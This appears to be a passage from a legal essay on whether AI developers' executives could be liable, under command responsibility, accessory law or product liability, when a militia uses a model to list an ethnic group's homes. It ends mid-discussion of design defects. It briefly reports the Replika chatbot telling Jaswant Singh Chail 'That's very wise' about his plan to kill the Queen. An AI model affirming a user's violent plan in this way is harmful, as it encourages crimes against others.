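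Amnesty International argued that Article 28(a) imposes a more active duty on commanders than customary law does. The tribunals' test requires a commander to respond to alarming information when it reaches him, and Article 28(a) also requires him to make sure that it can reach him. If he has set up an effective reporting system and still does not learn of a crime, a court should acquit him. The ICC's pre-trial judges took a similar view, describing "should have known" as a form of negligence and holding that a commander must take steps to find out what his troops are doing, even if he has no information about crimes.

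The ICC judges supported this by quoting the Blaškić trial judgment. A commentary published by International Justice Monitor criticised them for failing to mention that the appeal judges had rejected the quoted passage. The omission was embarrassing, but it does not weaken their conclusion much, because the appeal judges in Blaškić were interpreting the phrase "had reason to know". The Rome Statute uses different wording, which its drafters had discussed as a negligence standard, and the ICC judges acknowledged that the two tests differ.

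The wording of Article 28(b) does not make it easier to convict a civilian. "Clearly indicated" seems to require more than the alarming information in Strugar's case, since a report may justify an inquiry without making anything clear. "Consciously" suggests that the superior must have been aware of the information. An unread report, which may be enough under Čelebići, would then not be enough under Article 28(b). An executive who told his staff never to send him bad news would be a harder case, because he would have avoided information deliberately but might never have had any that clearly indicated a crime.

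### Negligence and responsibility for atrocities

Some scholars think that negligence should not be enough to convict even a military commander. *Exploring justice in extreme cases* (Robinson, 2020) discusses their objections before defending the "should have known" standard. Mirjan Damaška considered it inappropriate to associate a superior with murderers, torturers or rapists just because he negligently failed to realise what his subordinates were about to do. William Schabas objected that nobody can logically commit a crime of intent by negligence. This objection is especially strong for genocide, since a commander could share liability for it without wanting to destroy any group.

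Robinson replies that criminal negligence is a gross failure to take care in an activity that is obviously dangerous to others, which is much worse than a slip by a busy officer. We blame a driver who pays no attention to the road, even if he did not notice a risk. Robinson also argues that command responsibility makes the superior an accessory to the crime, not its main perpetrator. Accessories generally need not share the perpetrator's intent. Someone who knowingly helps with a genocide can be guilty of aiding it even if he does not want to destroy the group.

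This still leaves a gap between knowingly helping with crimes and negligently failing to learn of them. To close it, Robinson compares two commanders. One requires proper reports, learns of a strong risk of crimes and goes ahead, hoping that none will happen. The other cares so little about crimes that she never sets up a reporting system, so she learns nothing. If the test were awareness, a court would convict the first and acquit the second, although the second showed greater contempt for the victims. Robinson thinks the tribunals' test can also be too harsh, because it treats a commander as having notice of every report that reaches her, even if she had no reasonable chance to read it.

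His argument is persuasive about commanders, though the difference between the tests may be smaller than he suggests. The Čelebići judges' remark about deliberately refraining from finding out could apply to a commander who banned reports. Robinson welcomes that idea but doubts that it fits the rest of the tribunals' law, which requires that alarming information was available to the superior.

Robinson's defence of the standard is much less persuasive when applied to AI executives, and he does not offer it for them. It depends on what armies are like. Commanders have a duty to watch their troops because they train them to use violence, arm them, weaken their inhibitions and subject them to discipline. Robinson accepts that this does not describe most civilian superiors, and he thinks a test of awareness may be appropriate for them. A developer does not train its users for violence, and usually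 does not choose them. The comparison with an army would be closer if the model could give substantial help with mass killing, such as by designing a pathogen. Even then, the argument would support a duty to take care with a dangerous product, but would not show that an executive should share liability for whatever crimes people commit with it.

### Four warnings about the militia

We can apply each test to information that a developer might have about the militia. We assume that the militia's officer is the executive's subordinate, although he almost certainly is not. We also assume that the information arrives before the killings and that the executive does nothing about it.

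Before release, the developer's testers find that the model can combine voter rolls and phone records into lists of an ethnic group's members and their addresses. Some months later, executives receive a report that several dozen accounts, which it does not identify, have used the model to select civilians for armed attacks. An automated filter then flags a militia's account, but nobody reads the flag. Finally, an executive reads a reviewer's written warning that the account belongs to a militia officer, that his fighters have killed members of this ethnic group before, and that he appears to be preparing another attack.

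| Information | Actual knowledge | Had reason to know | Should have known | Consciously disregarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of what the model can do | No | No, because it reveals nothing about the militia | Not by itself, but a careful superior might watch for such requests | No |
| Report of misuse across many accounts | No | Arguable; depends on how closely it fits the militia | Probably, if a reasonable search would have found the account | Probably not |
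| Unread flag on the militia's account | No | Perhaps, if it was alarming and available to the executive | Yes, if a reasonable review system would have caught it in time | No |
| Written warning from staff | Probably, if he believed it | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless he had a good reason to discount it |

The test result is the weakest evidence because it is about a tool. A soldier's violent character puts his commander on notice because the soldier is the commander's subordinate. If a court treated the model as the subordinate, a bad test result would be rather like a report of a violent soldier. Coco imagines a general who deploys an autonomous weapon despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. There the known fault leads directly to the deaths, whereas in the militia example the model works as intended and someone has to decide to use it for murder.

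The report is more useful to a prosecutor because it concerns what users have done. By the reasoning in Krnojelac's case, it would alert the executive to a massacre only if it described similar crimes. A report about fraud would not be enough, however many accounts it covered.

An automated flag identifies the right account, but it may be a poor guide to what the user is planning. Suppose that a developer has 100 million accounts, that 1,000 belong to people planning violence, and that its filter flags 90 per cent of these and 0.1 per cent of the others. It would produce about 100,900 flags, of which 900 would be correct, fewer than one in a hundred. Such a flag does not clearly indicate a crime, but it might still justify opening the file, which is all that the tribunals' test requires. However, the risk in Strugar's case was "not slight or remote", so a judge might consider the flag alone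 insufficient and the officer's requests sufficient, if the executive could have read them. The head of the review team would be easier to convict than a chief executive with no practical access to the queue.

The written warning is the only one of these that would probably satisfy Article 28(b). Even then, much depends on its wording. If the reviewer had written only that the account broke the rules on personal data, the executive would have had no clear indication of murder. If he read the full warning and honestly thought it mistaken, he might not have had actual knowledge. But he would find it hard to deny that he had disregarded it unless he had asked someone to check. (A warning about an ordinary murder plot would raise a question of negligence and not one under Article 28.)

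### Knowing about some users and knowing about this one

A developer with 100 million users can be almost certain that some of them will use its model to commit crimes, but this does not mean it knows, or has reason to know, what the militia officer will do. The appeal judges in Bagilishema's case distinguished between information about the general situation and information that put a superior on notice that his subordinates might commit crimes. By that reasoning, knowing that massacres were taking place across Rwanda would not alone give a mayor reason to know that his own staff would take part.

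A prosecutor might reply that if the court has already accepted that users are subordinates, a report about users is a report about subordinates. The post-war commission did not require General Yamashita to know which soldier would kill next. This argument has some force, but it mainly shows how unusual users are as subordinates. Soldiers in an army have common training, orders and commanders, so widespread crimes suggest a failure of discipline that the general can correct. A developer's users may have nothing in common except the model, so the crimes of a few reveal little about the others.

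If knowing that some users would commit crimes were enough, an executive would have reason to know of almost every crime committed with the model. The ICTY appeal judges in Blaškić's case saw a similar problem with liability for ordering crimes. They held that knowledge of "any kind of risk, however low" could not be enough. There is always a possibility that troops will break the law, so that standard would make any commander who gave an order criminally responsible.

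Knowledge can also fall between these two kinds. A report that armed groups in one country are using the model to find civilians is more specific than a report about users in general. A report about several accounts that share the militia officer's payment details is almost as useful as one that names him. Since the tribunals required information that justified further inquiry, it would be sensible to draw the line where the information gives the executive somewhere specific to look. The developer of a hosted model may then be able to find the officer by searching its logs, but the developer of an open-weight model has no logs to search, so its knowledge is likely to remain general unless someone else reports him.

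Information about the officer's own past is better evidence, though its value depends on the test. The ICC's pre-trial judges rejected an argument that Bemba must have intended his troops' crimes because they had behaved similarly in earlier operations. The judges observed that past crimes do not necessarily mean that the same crimes will certainly happen again. Yet in discussing Article 28(a), they accepted that a failure to punish a group's past crimes may indicate a future risk. The officer's record could therefore show that a military commander should have known of the danger without showing that an executive, judged under Article 28(b), consciously disregarded a clear indication of it. The executive would have less reason than the commander to order a search of the logs, since what he found might be used against him.

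In the more realistic case, where the subordinate is an employee, the executive also needs to know something about the employee. A flag on the militia's account may show him that the officer is planning murder, but not that a reviewer has understood the plan and decided to help by keeping the account open. He would have a clear indication of the reviewer's crime only if someone told him that the reviewer knew what the lists were for and was leaving the account open anyway.

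## What a superior must have done to stop the crime

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, an executive who read a written warning about the militia's account would be liable only if he then failed to take all the "necessary and reasonable measures" in his power to prevent the crimes, repress them, or refer them to authorities who can investigate and prosecute. This wording is the same for commanders and civilians, so cases about commanders are a better guide to what an executive must do than to what he must have known.

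### Preventing, repressing and reporting

A superior's duty depends largely on when he learns of the crime. If a colonel's soldiers are about to shoot prisoners, he must try to prevent it. Once the shooting has begun, he must repress it, which means stopping the men and may also mean disciplining them. If he cannot punish them himself, he must report them to someone who can.

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that preventing and punishing crimes are separate duties, so fulfilling one does not excuse failing the other. Suppose the colonel knew on Monday that his men planned to shoot prisoners on Tuesday, and did nothing. He would still be liable if he court-martialled them on Wednesday, because he had failed to prevent the crime. If later punishment excused that failure, a commander could let his men commit crimes and then avoid liability by punishing a few of them.

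According to Buchan and Tsagourias, a measure is "necessary" if it is appropriate for carrying out the duty, and "reasonable" if it falls within the commander's effective control. Their examples include protesting against criminal conduct, pressing a higher authority to act, suspending violent subordinates and postponing an operation. A commander should also issue orders aimed at the particular crimes. A routine reminder to obey the law may not be enough if the commander has received a specific warning.

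### Bemba's conviction and acquittal

Jean-Pierre Bemba founded the MLC, a political party in the north-west of the Democratic Republic of Congo, and commanded its armed wing. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president put down a rebellion. They stayed until March 2003. In 2016 ICC trial judges convicted him, as their commander, of murder, rape and pillaging, and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

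Bemba responded to the reports of crimes by setting up an inquiry and a commission, addressing his troops and writing to the United Nations' representative in the country. A court martial also tried some soldiers. The trial judges called all this "a grossly inadequate response". The inquiry had not pursued reports of rape, and the commission had looked only at pillaging. The judges thought Bemba should also have trained his troops properly, paid and fed them well enough that they had less reason to loot, kept them away from civilians, and withdrawn them sooner.

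On 8 June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted Bemba by three to two. The majority overturned part of the conviction because it concerned acts outside the charges, and the rest because they found serious errors in the trial judges' reasoning about what Bemba should have done (International Criminal Court, *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo*, 2018). Eboe-Osuji (2018) wrote in *Concurring Separate Opinion of Judge Eboe-Osuji* that there was ample evidence of the victims' suffering and that the question was whether Bemba was criminally responsible for it.

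The majority held that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure. He may weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each measure, including its effect on his military operations, and choose the least disruptive one that he can reasonably expect to work. Judges must identify specific measures that were available to him and that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken. They must not use hindsight to compare the crimes with a list of things he might have done.

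*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański* (2018) said that the trial judges had already followed these principles, not that the principles were wrong. An expert contribution to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* was more critical of the majority, arguing that the words "all" and "necessary" call for a high standard and that the majority set quite a low one.

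The majority acquitted Bemba because it found that the trial judges had not properly established that he had done too little. It did not find that he had done enough. The dissenters objected that the majority had relied on doubts about a small part of the evidence without reviewing the rest. An executive would therefore be unwise to treat Bemba's inquiries as a model of what the law requires.

### Distance, poor results and fair notice

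The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a "remote commander" whose troops were in a foreign country. Bemba's investigators needed local help with access, language and contact with civilians, so his inquiry had included local officials. The dissenters thought that including these officials showed he could overcome the difficulties, and they noted that two of his missions had worked in the country during the conflict.

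The dissenters are more convincing on the facts, but the majority did not make distance a complete defence. It accepted that Bemba retained some ability to investigate. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that a general distinction between near and distant commanders would let the distant ones shirk their duties.

The judges also disagreed about measures that turn out badly. The majority held that a commander is not at fault merely because an independent inquiry does poor work. In its view, a court must ask whether the inquiry's failings were serious, whether the commander knew of them, and whether he had the practical ability and the authority to correct them. The dissenters thought it did not matter who was to blame. In their view, a commander has not done his duty if the results are unsatisfactory and he does not follow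 up with other measures open to him.

The trial judges had found that Bemba acted mainly to protect the MLC's public image. The majority replied that a commander must act in good faith, but that a wish to protect his troops' reputation does not make his measures inadequate. By the same reasoning, closing an account would not be an inadequate measure just because an executive did it for fear of bad publicity.

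Finally, the majority held that prosecutors must tell the accused which measures he should have taken. Prosecutors had not told Bemba that they would fault him for failing to redeploy his troops away from civilians, so he had no chance to argue that redeployment was impractical or would have exposed people to friendly fire. The dissenters thought he had enough notice, because the charges described his control over deployments in detail and accused him of delaying the withdrawal by at least a month. The majority's rule would be especially useful to an AI executive, because after any disaster engineers can think of another safeguard that the company might have tried. Prosecutors would have to specify before trial which safeguards the executive should have used.

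### Whether the failure must have caused the crime

Article 28 refers to crimes committed "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise control properly, which seems to mean that the failure must have helped cause the crime. The prosecutors in Bemba's appeal argued that the phrase refers to the superior's liability, so the crime itself need not result from his failure. They pointed out that the Yugoslavia tribunal did not require causation.

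The majority did not settle the point, but the dissenters rejected the prosecutors' reading. They noted that the Yugoslavia tribunal's statute does not contain the phrase "as a result of", and they thought it contrary to basic principles of criminal law to hold someone responsible for a crime he has no connection to. In *Separate Opinion of Steiner* (2016), Steiner, one of the trial judges, had also doubted the claim that no international instrument requires causation. She traced the wording of Article 28 to Article 86(1) of Additional Protocol I.

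The judges who required causation disagreed about how strong the causal link had to be. The pre-trial judges thought it enough that the commander's omission increased the risk of the crimes. The trial judges said that causation would clearly exist if proper control by the commander would have prevented the crimes, but that the law requires less. They did not agree on how much less. Kuniko Ozaki asked whether the crimes were a reasonably foreseeable result. Steiner required a high probability that, if the commander had done his duty, his forces would not have committed the crime, or not in the same manner. The dissenters adopted Steiner's test and thought a stricter one unworkable, because one can nearly always imagine some unlikely event that would have led the troops to commit the crime anyway.

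Failing to punish a crime is harder to fit into any of these tests, since it cannot cause something that has already happened. The pre-trial judges observed that it can make *further* crimes more likely. The dissenters would therefore convict a commander who fails to punish only if later crimes result. Suppose a commander first hears of a massacre the day after it happens and protects the killers. If they never kill again, on the dissenters' view he would apparently not be liable under Article 28, even though it expressly requires him to report them.

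Some scholars would solve this problem by asking whether his failure to punish the killers caused their impunity. The dissenters answered that Article 28 refers to crimes that result from the failure, not to impunity. Other scholars would look for an earlier lapse in supervision that led to the massacre. But if there was one, a court could almost certainly convict him of failing to prevent the massacre, so the duty to punish would add nothing.

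### A separate offence of neglect

These difficulties are much smaller if command responsibility is a separate offence. Jackson (2022), in *Causation and the legal character of command responsibility after Bemba*, notes that all the judges in *Bemba* treated it as a way of being liable for the subordinates' crimes. He identifies four positions on causation among them and finds none convincing, because each has the tensions that come with that assumption. Jackson proposes that the ICC read Article 28 as creating a separate offence of omission. The commander who protects the killers would then be guilty of his own neglect, and the court would not have to explain how he caused a massacre that had already ended.

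Buchan and Tsagourias also see command responsibility as dereliction of duty. They use this view to argue that a new commander should have to deal with crimes committed under his predecessor, although international courts have rejected that.

The main obstacle is the text of Article 28, which makes a superior "criminally responsible for crimes within the jurisdiction of the Court". That seems to mean responsibility for the murders themselves. An ICC judge would also have to explain how removing the causation requirement is compatible with the duty to construe crimes strictly. The idea is more useful to legislators, who could punish an executive for ignoring a warning without holding him responsible for murder.

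### Closing the militia's account

We can assume again, though this is unlikely, that the militia's officer is the executive's subordinate. A week before the killings, while the officer is still compiling his lists, the executive reads the reviewer's warning. The obvious measure is to close the account. This takes minutes, loses the company one customer, and works equally well from any distance. Distance would be a better excuse for failing to investigate the killings or arrest anyone.

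Under the majority's approach, the executive would not have to withdraw the model from all its users, or cut off the whole country, if he could reasonably expect that closing one account would stop the crime. If his staff closed the wrong account by mistake, the majority would ask whether he knew of the mistake and could have corrected it. But if he left the account open and called the police only after the killings, he would still have failed to prevent them.

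If the officer has already downloaded the lists when the warning arrives, closing his account would do little good. Alerting the police, peacekeepers or the people on the lists would be most likely to save lives. The executive might have to find an authority that is not allied with the militia. Buchan and Tsagourias similarly suggest that a commander who cannot recall a cyber weapon from a closed network may have to tell the enemy that it is there.

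The developer of an open-weight model cannot stop someone from using it by closing an account, and the majority in Bemba's case held that a commander is not to blame for failing to do what he had no power to do. The developer could still pass on a warning if it received one.

### Other accounts and other models

The executive might argue that closing the account would have made no difference, because the officer could have opened another or switched to an open-weight model.

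The possibility that the officer would find a substitute is a poor excuse for doing nothing. A week before the killings, the executive did not know whether he would find one, how long it would take him or how well it would work. Even a few days' delay might have let people flee. A colonel who leaves the armoury unlocked for men he knows to be planning murder cannot excuse himself by saying that they could have bought rifles in the market. If he could, no supplier would have to act as long as others could supply the same thing.

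The dissenters in Bemba's case rejected a related argument. They concluded that he still had a duty to do what he could, even though the Central African Republic and Chad had agreed to investigate the allegations. If the executive expects the officer to return under another name, he also has reason to do more than close the account. He could report the officer and have staff look for related accounts. He would have a good excuse for not taking a measure only if it was plainly useless at the time, for example because he knew that the officer had already abandoned the account for an open-weight model.

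A much better argument against causation is that the officer might have found another model. Suppose the chance of the killings was 90 per cent with the account open and 60 per cent with it closed. Leaving it open increased the risk, which would satisfy the pre-trial judges. But closing it would have prevented the killings in only 30 of every 90 cases in which they would otherwise have happened. That one-in-three chance falls short of the high probability that Steiner and the dissenters required. The point would not have mattered at the Yugoslavia tribunal, where causation was not an element.

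A prosecutor might rely on the other half of Steiner's test and argue that, with a different model, the militia would have committed the crime in a different manner. The lists might have been less accurate or taken longer to compile. This argument is sound if the difference would probably have saved some of the victims. Almost every omission affects some detail of what follows, so if any difference were enough, causation would hardly be a requirement. If an open-weight model would have produced the same lists the next morning, a court applying Steiner's test should probably acquit the executive, however callous he was. It could still convict him of a separate offence of neglect, because he ignored the warning.

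Substitutes matter less in the more realistic case, where the subordinate is a reviewer who knowingly keeps the account open. The reviewer's crime is assisting the murders. The executive could almost certainly have ended that assistance by ordering the account closed in time, even if the militia had then obtained its lists elsewhere. He is answerable for his employee's crime, though his lawyers would argue that the murders are what matter and that they would have happened anyway.

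## Knowingly helping someone else's crime

An executive who is nobody's superior may still be an accessory. To convict him of helping the militia to kill, a prosecutor would have to prove that he helped with the murders and had a guilty state of mind, but not that the militia's officer was his subordinate or that he could have punished anyone. Accessory liability therefore suits a supplier much better than command responsibility does. But an accessory must at least know that he is helping with a crime, and some courts also require that he means to help. An executive who should have known about the militia's plans but did not is not an accessory, however careless he was.

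The ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, illustrates the difference. The judges were not satisfied that he could give orders to the militia's other commanders or punish them, so they could not have convicted him under command responsibility. They convicted him because he had helped get weapons to the fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro and knew what they intended to do there.

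### Knowledge and purpose in international law

At the Yugoslavia tribunal and similar courts, an accessory's help had to contribute substantially to the crime. Coco explains that the helper does not need an agreement with the criminal, and that the help may come long before the crime and from far away. So a developer in California could assist murders on another continent. The tribunals also did not require proof that the crime would have failed without the help. The argument that the militia could have used another model is therefore weaker here than under the causation test that Steiner proposed for superiors, but it might still lead a court to find that the help was not substantial.

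The tribunals required the helper to know that he was assisting a crime, but he did not have to want it to happen. In the *Tadić* case, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held that awareness of the crime's essential elements was enough. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute is stricter, because it covers only someone who helps "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Coco reads this as requiring the helper to intend to assist. He imagines an intelligence officer who oversees a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. The officer recognises that the government could misuse the system but justifies it as necessary for national security, and the government then rounds up the people the system has flagged. The officer's guilt would depend on whether the court requires purpose or only knowledge.

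The same question matters to companies. An executive who keeps serving a customer he knows is committing murder, because he wants the fees, would probably meet the tribunals' test, but he could argue at the ICC that his purpose was to make money. Prosecutors there could instead use Article 25(3)(d), which the judges applied to Katanga. It covers intentional contributions to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or purpose, or know that the group intends to commit the crime. Coco thinks this may cover a technology supplier who provides or maintains an AI system knowing that the client intends to use it for crime. The provision would not apply if the customer were a lone killer, but a militia is plainly a group. The judges in Katanga's case also required the contribution to be significant, so a baker who sells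 the fighters bread should not be liable.

### The Zyklon B trial

In March 1946, a British military court in Hamburg applied a knowledge test to suppliers. The defendants came from Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that sold Zyklon B, a pesticide that releases hydrogen cyanide, and taught customers how to use it. The German armed forces and the concentration camps used Zyklon B to kill lice, which spread typhus, and the SS used it to murder people at Auschwitz. Bruno Tesch owned the firm, Karl Weinbacher ran it while Tesch was travelling, and Joachim Drosihn was its senior gassing technician. Prosecutors charged all three with supplying the gas while knowing that the camps would use it to exterminate Allied nationals.

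The court consisted of army officers, and a lawyer called the judge advocate advised them on the law. He told them that the prosecutors had to prove that Zyklon B had killed Allied nationals, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for. He did not tell them to ask whether the accused had wanted anyone to die.

Most of the dispute was about what the defendants knew. Tesch said he had known only of the gas being used for disinfection. But a former bookkeeper testified to having read a travel report in which Tesch described advising army officers to kill Jews with prussic acid instead of shooting them. A former secretary said that Tesch had told her the gas was killing people. The prosecutors had no such direct evidence against Weinbacher, so they relied on his position, his access to the travel reports and the amount of gas that went to Auschwitz. The officers hearing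 the case convicted both men, and the British hanged them in May 1946.

The officers acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate had told them that Drosihn could not be guilty, whatever he knew, unless he was in a position to influence or prevent the deliveries to Auschwitz. The officers gave no reasons for their verdicts, so this advice is the best evidence of how they reached them.

The trial is an uncomfortable precedent for a developer because Zyklon B's ordinary use did not protect Tesch once he knew it was also being used to kill people. Drosihn's acquittal would help a safety researcher who understands what the militia is doing but has no say in whether its account stays open. Weinbacher's case suggests that a court may infer what executives knew from the papers that cross their desks, though a modern court should want more evidence. But Tesch's firm filled particular orders for a particular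 camp, and its product was the murder weapon, whereas a developer's computers answer millions of people without anyone at the company looking at the requests.

### American suppliers and their customers

American judges have recently been much more lenient with suppliers who more closely resemble AI developers. The leading cases are civil, but a prosecutor is unlikely to find it easier to win. In two of them, the Supreme Court drew its test partly from criminal cases and rejected the claims before trial, even though it assumed the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true.

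In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and did too little to remove it. They relied on a statute that makes people liable for aiding international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the Court unanimously read this to require "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The justices were wary of imposing liability for "mere passive nonfeasance", or failure to act. They considered the companies passive even though their algorithms had recommended ISIS posts to some users, because the algorithms sorted all content in the same way. They feared that a broader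 reading of the statute could make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods.

*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* concerned guns that American dealers had sold to traffickers for Mexican drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most such lawsuits, but Mexico invoked an exception for companies that take part in unlawful sales. On 5 June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer does not become the accomplice of independent dealers by failing to make them obey the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). The justices had little doubt that the manufacturers knew some dealers were breaking the law, but Mexico had not identified particular unlawful sales that the manufacturers had helped with. The manufacturers also sold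 through distributors they did not control, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers supplied the cartels. *Justices reject Mexico's suit* (Howe) reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson also faulted Mexico for attacking industry practices that legislatures and voters had declined to prohibit.

The supplier had much more specific warnings in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over about two years, a company working for Sony and other music owners sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had apparently used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying. Sony also pointed to statements by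 employees who did not want to lose subscribers' money. A jury awarded the music owners $1 billion.

On 25 March 2026 all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider must *intend* its customers to use the service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service was tailored to it, meaning it had no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringers and failing to cut them off is not enough. Thomas also quoted an earlier ruling that copyright law had no precedent for holding a seller liable merely because it had "constructive knowledge" of what customers might do, meaning roughly that it should have known. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, observes that the majority seemingly rejected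 an older test that required only knowledge and a material contribution.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, which sometimes lets a court infer intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, may be liable for the shooting even if he did not want it to happen. Cox did not know enough for a court to infer intent, because each notice identified only an internet connection, which anyone in the household or a neighbour with the password might have used. Sotomayor objected that the majority would protect a provider even if a customer told it that another company had cut him off for piracy.

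So a supplier's protection for passive service depends on what it knows, except in copyright. *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* protect a company that knows some of its customers are criminals but cannot connect its help to a particular crime. Only the majority in *Cox* would protect a company that knows who the criminal is and what he is doing. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* suggests the ruling could have implications for generative AI services. But *Cox* should not settle a case about murder, because the majority was reluctant to expand liability under a copyright statute that does not mention accessories.

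The Court has also left room to treat dangerous products differently. In *Taamneh* it cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), which upheld a drug company's conviction for conspiring with a small-town doctor. The company had sold him far more morphine than he could have used lawfully. That case is closer to the Zyklon B trial than to *Cox*, and a case about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might be too.

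### Whether a tailored plan is passive

A social network carries what its users write, but a model writes something new in response to a request. If the militia officer asks it to arrange his targets' addresses into a route for his fighters, it does work that he would otherwise need a skilled clerk to do. If a clerk did this knowing what the route was for, his help would not be passive.

English law would ask whether the clerk had assisted or encouraged the crime and had intended to do so. Even slight encouragement can be enough. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who climbed into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow in December 2021, intending to kill the Queen. When he had told a companion chatbot on the Replika app that this was his purpose, it had replied "That's very wise". Krook thinks that a human who had encouraged him like this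 would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But Krook also notes that software cannot have a guilty mind in law, and the judge who sentenced Chail did not focus on whether Replika was liable. (Prosecutors may have to face the same difficulty in Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI.)

A developer would answer that it did nothing special for the militia. Everyone uses the same software, and no employee chose to write the route. Recommendation algorithms also give each user a different result, yet the justices in *Taamneh* considered them passive. The developer could add that the justices in *Cox* used "tailored" to mean designed for infringement, not producing a different answer for each customer. On that reading, a general-purpose model with many lawful uses would not become a service tailored to murder by writing one murderer's plan.

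The comparison with recommendation algorithms is the weakest of these points. A model that plans the militia's route supplies part of the skill the crime requires, while an algorithm that recommends an ISIS video only promotes something others made. The plaintiffs in *Taamneh* also struggled to connect the platforms to the attack in Istanbul, but there is little doubt about the connection when fighters go from door to door with the model's list. These differences matter because the Court considered help and knowledge together, so stronger evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other.

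The developer has a stronger defense on its state of mind. However actively the model helps, nobody at the company can be an accessory unless somebody there knows about that help. A worrying test result from before release would not be enough, since the gun makers knew at least as much about their dealers and that knowledge did not suffice. A tailored plan therefore meets the requirement of assistance much more easily than hosting a post does, but it doesn't make a guilty mind any easier to prove.

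The position would be different if the company's own staff had done the tailoring. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that Cisco, an American technology company, had built the Chinese government a surveillance system for finding them. According to Sotomayor's dissent, they alleged that Cisco had promised in its marketing to adapt the system to the campaign against the movement, and that officials had used it to identify, arrest and torture thousands of people. If the allegations are true, Cisco did far more than passively provide a service.

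The victims still lost at the Supreme Court, where the majority held on 23 June 2026 that courts may not create new claims for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that foreigners had used to sue over human rights abuses. It also held that a separate statute on torture does not cover people who merely aid a torturer. The Court did not decide whether Cisco's alleged help was culpable. According to the list of questions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026), the justices had declined to consider whether an accessory under the 1789 law must act with purpose or only with knowledge. Foreign victims of the militia would therefore have to sue an American developer under some other law, however much its staff had known.

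### Helping the militia

Nobody at the company is an accessory under international or American law while the flag on the militia's account is unread. If a reviewer understands the flag but keeps the account open for the fees, and the model then produces more lists, the reviewer is knowingly helping. So is an executive who reads the reviewer's warning and decides to keep the customer, and the prosecutor no longer has to treat anyone as the executive's subordinate.

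The executive's lawyers would say that he merely failed to close an account, as Cox did. A prosecutor could reply that the company kept supplying the militia, since its computers did new work for each request, much as Tesch's firm filled each new order. The reply is persuasive if the executive knew which customer was planning which crime. Under the tribunals' test he would probably be guilty. At the ICC he could still dispute that he had the purpose of facilitating murder, so Article 25(3)(d) would be the safer charge. An American court that followed Sotomayor's reasoning might infer intent, but only if he was nearly certain what would happen. The reviewer wrote only that the officer appeared to be preparing an attack, so the executive could honestly have been unsure.

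The order of events may decide the case. If the officer had downloaded everything before anyone at the company understood his plans, the company gave its help innocently. The executive's silence afterwards would not ordinarily make him an accessory, because accessory liability does not include a superior's duty to report crimes. Only a separate legal duty could oblige him to call the police.

The developer of an open-weight model has usually finished helping by the time it learns of the militia. It published the weights knowing that some people would misuse them, but *Smith & Wesson* suggests that such general knowledge is not enough for liability. The developer would be at risk if its engineers later adapted the model for the militia, knowing what the fighters wanted it for.

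An executive who avoids learning about a crime may still be treated as knowing about it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. An executive who already suspected murder and ordered staff not to open the militia's file could meet that test. A company that had simply never hired anyone to read its flags would not, so the law on accessories gives developers some reason not to read them.

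## Product liability for foreseeable misuse

Product liability requires a company that makes or sells a defective product to pay for the injuries the defect causes. The families of the people the militia killed could sue the developer, arguing that a model has a defective design if it will list an ethnic group's homes for anyone who asks. They would not have to show that the militia's officer was anyone's subordinate, or that anyone at the company had heard of him. The defendant would normally be the company, which would pay damages if it lost, but nobody would go to prison.

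The useful evidence also differs. A pre-release test showing that a model can make such lists does little to prove command responsibility, but it may be the families' best evidence in a product liability case because it shows that the company knew of a danger in its product. The unread flag on the officer's account would be more useful in a negligence claim about how the company handled one user.

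### Defective designs and missing warnings

Judges developed most American product liability law, which varies by state. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, summarised this law in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which does not bind courts but influences many of them. The Restatement describes three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks of harm and the product is not reasonably safe without it. It has a warning defect if the same is true of reasonable instructions or warnings.

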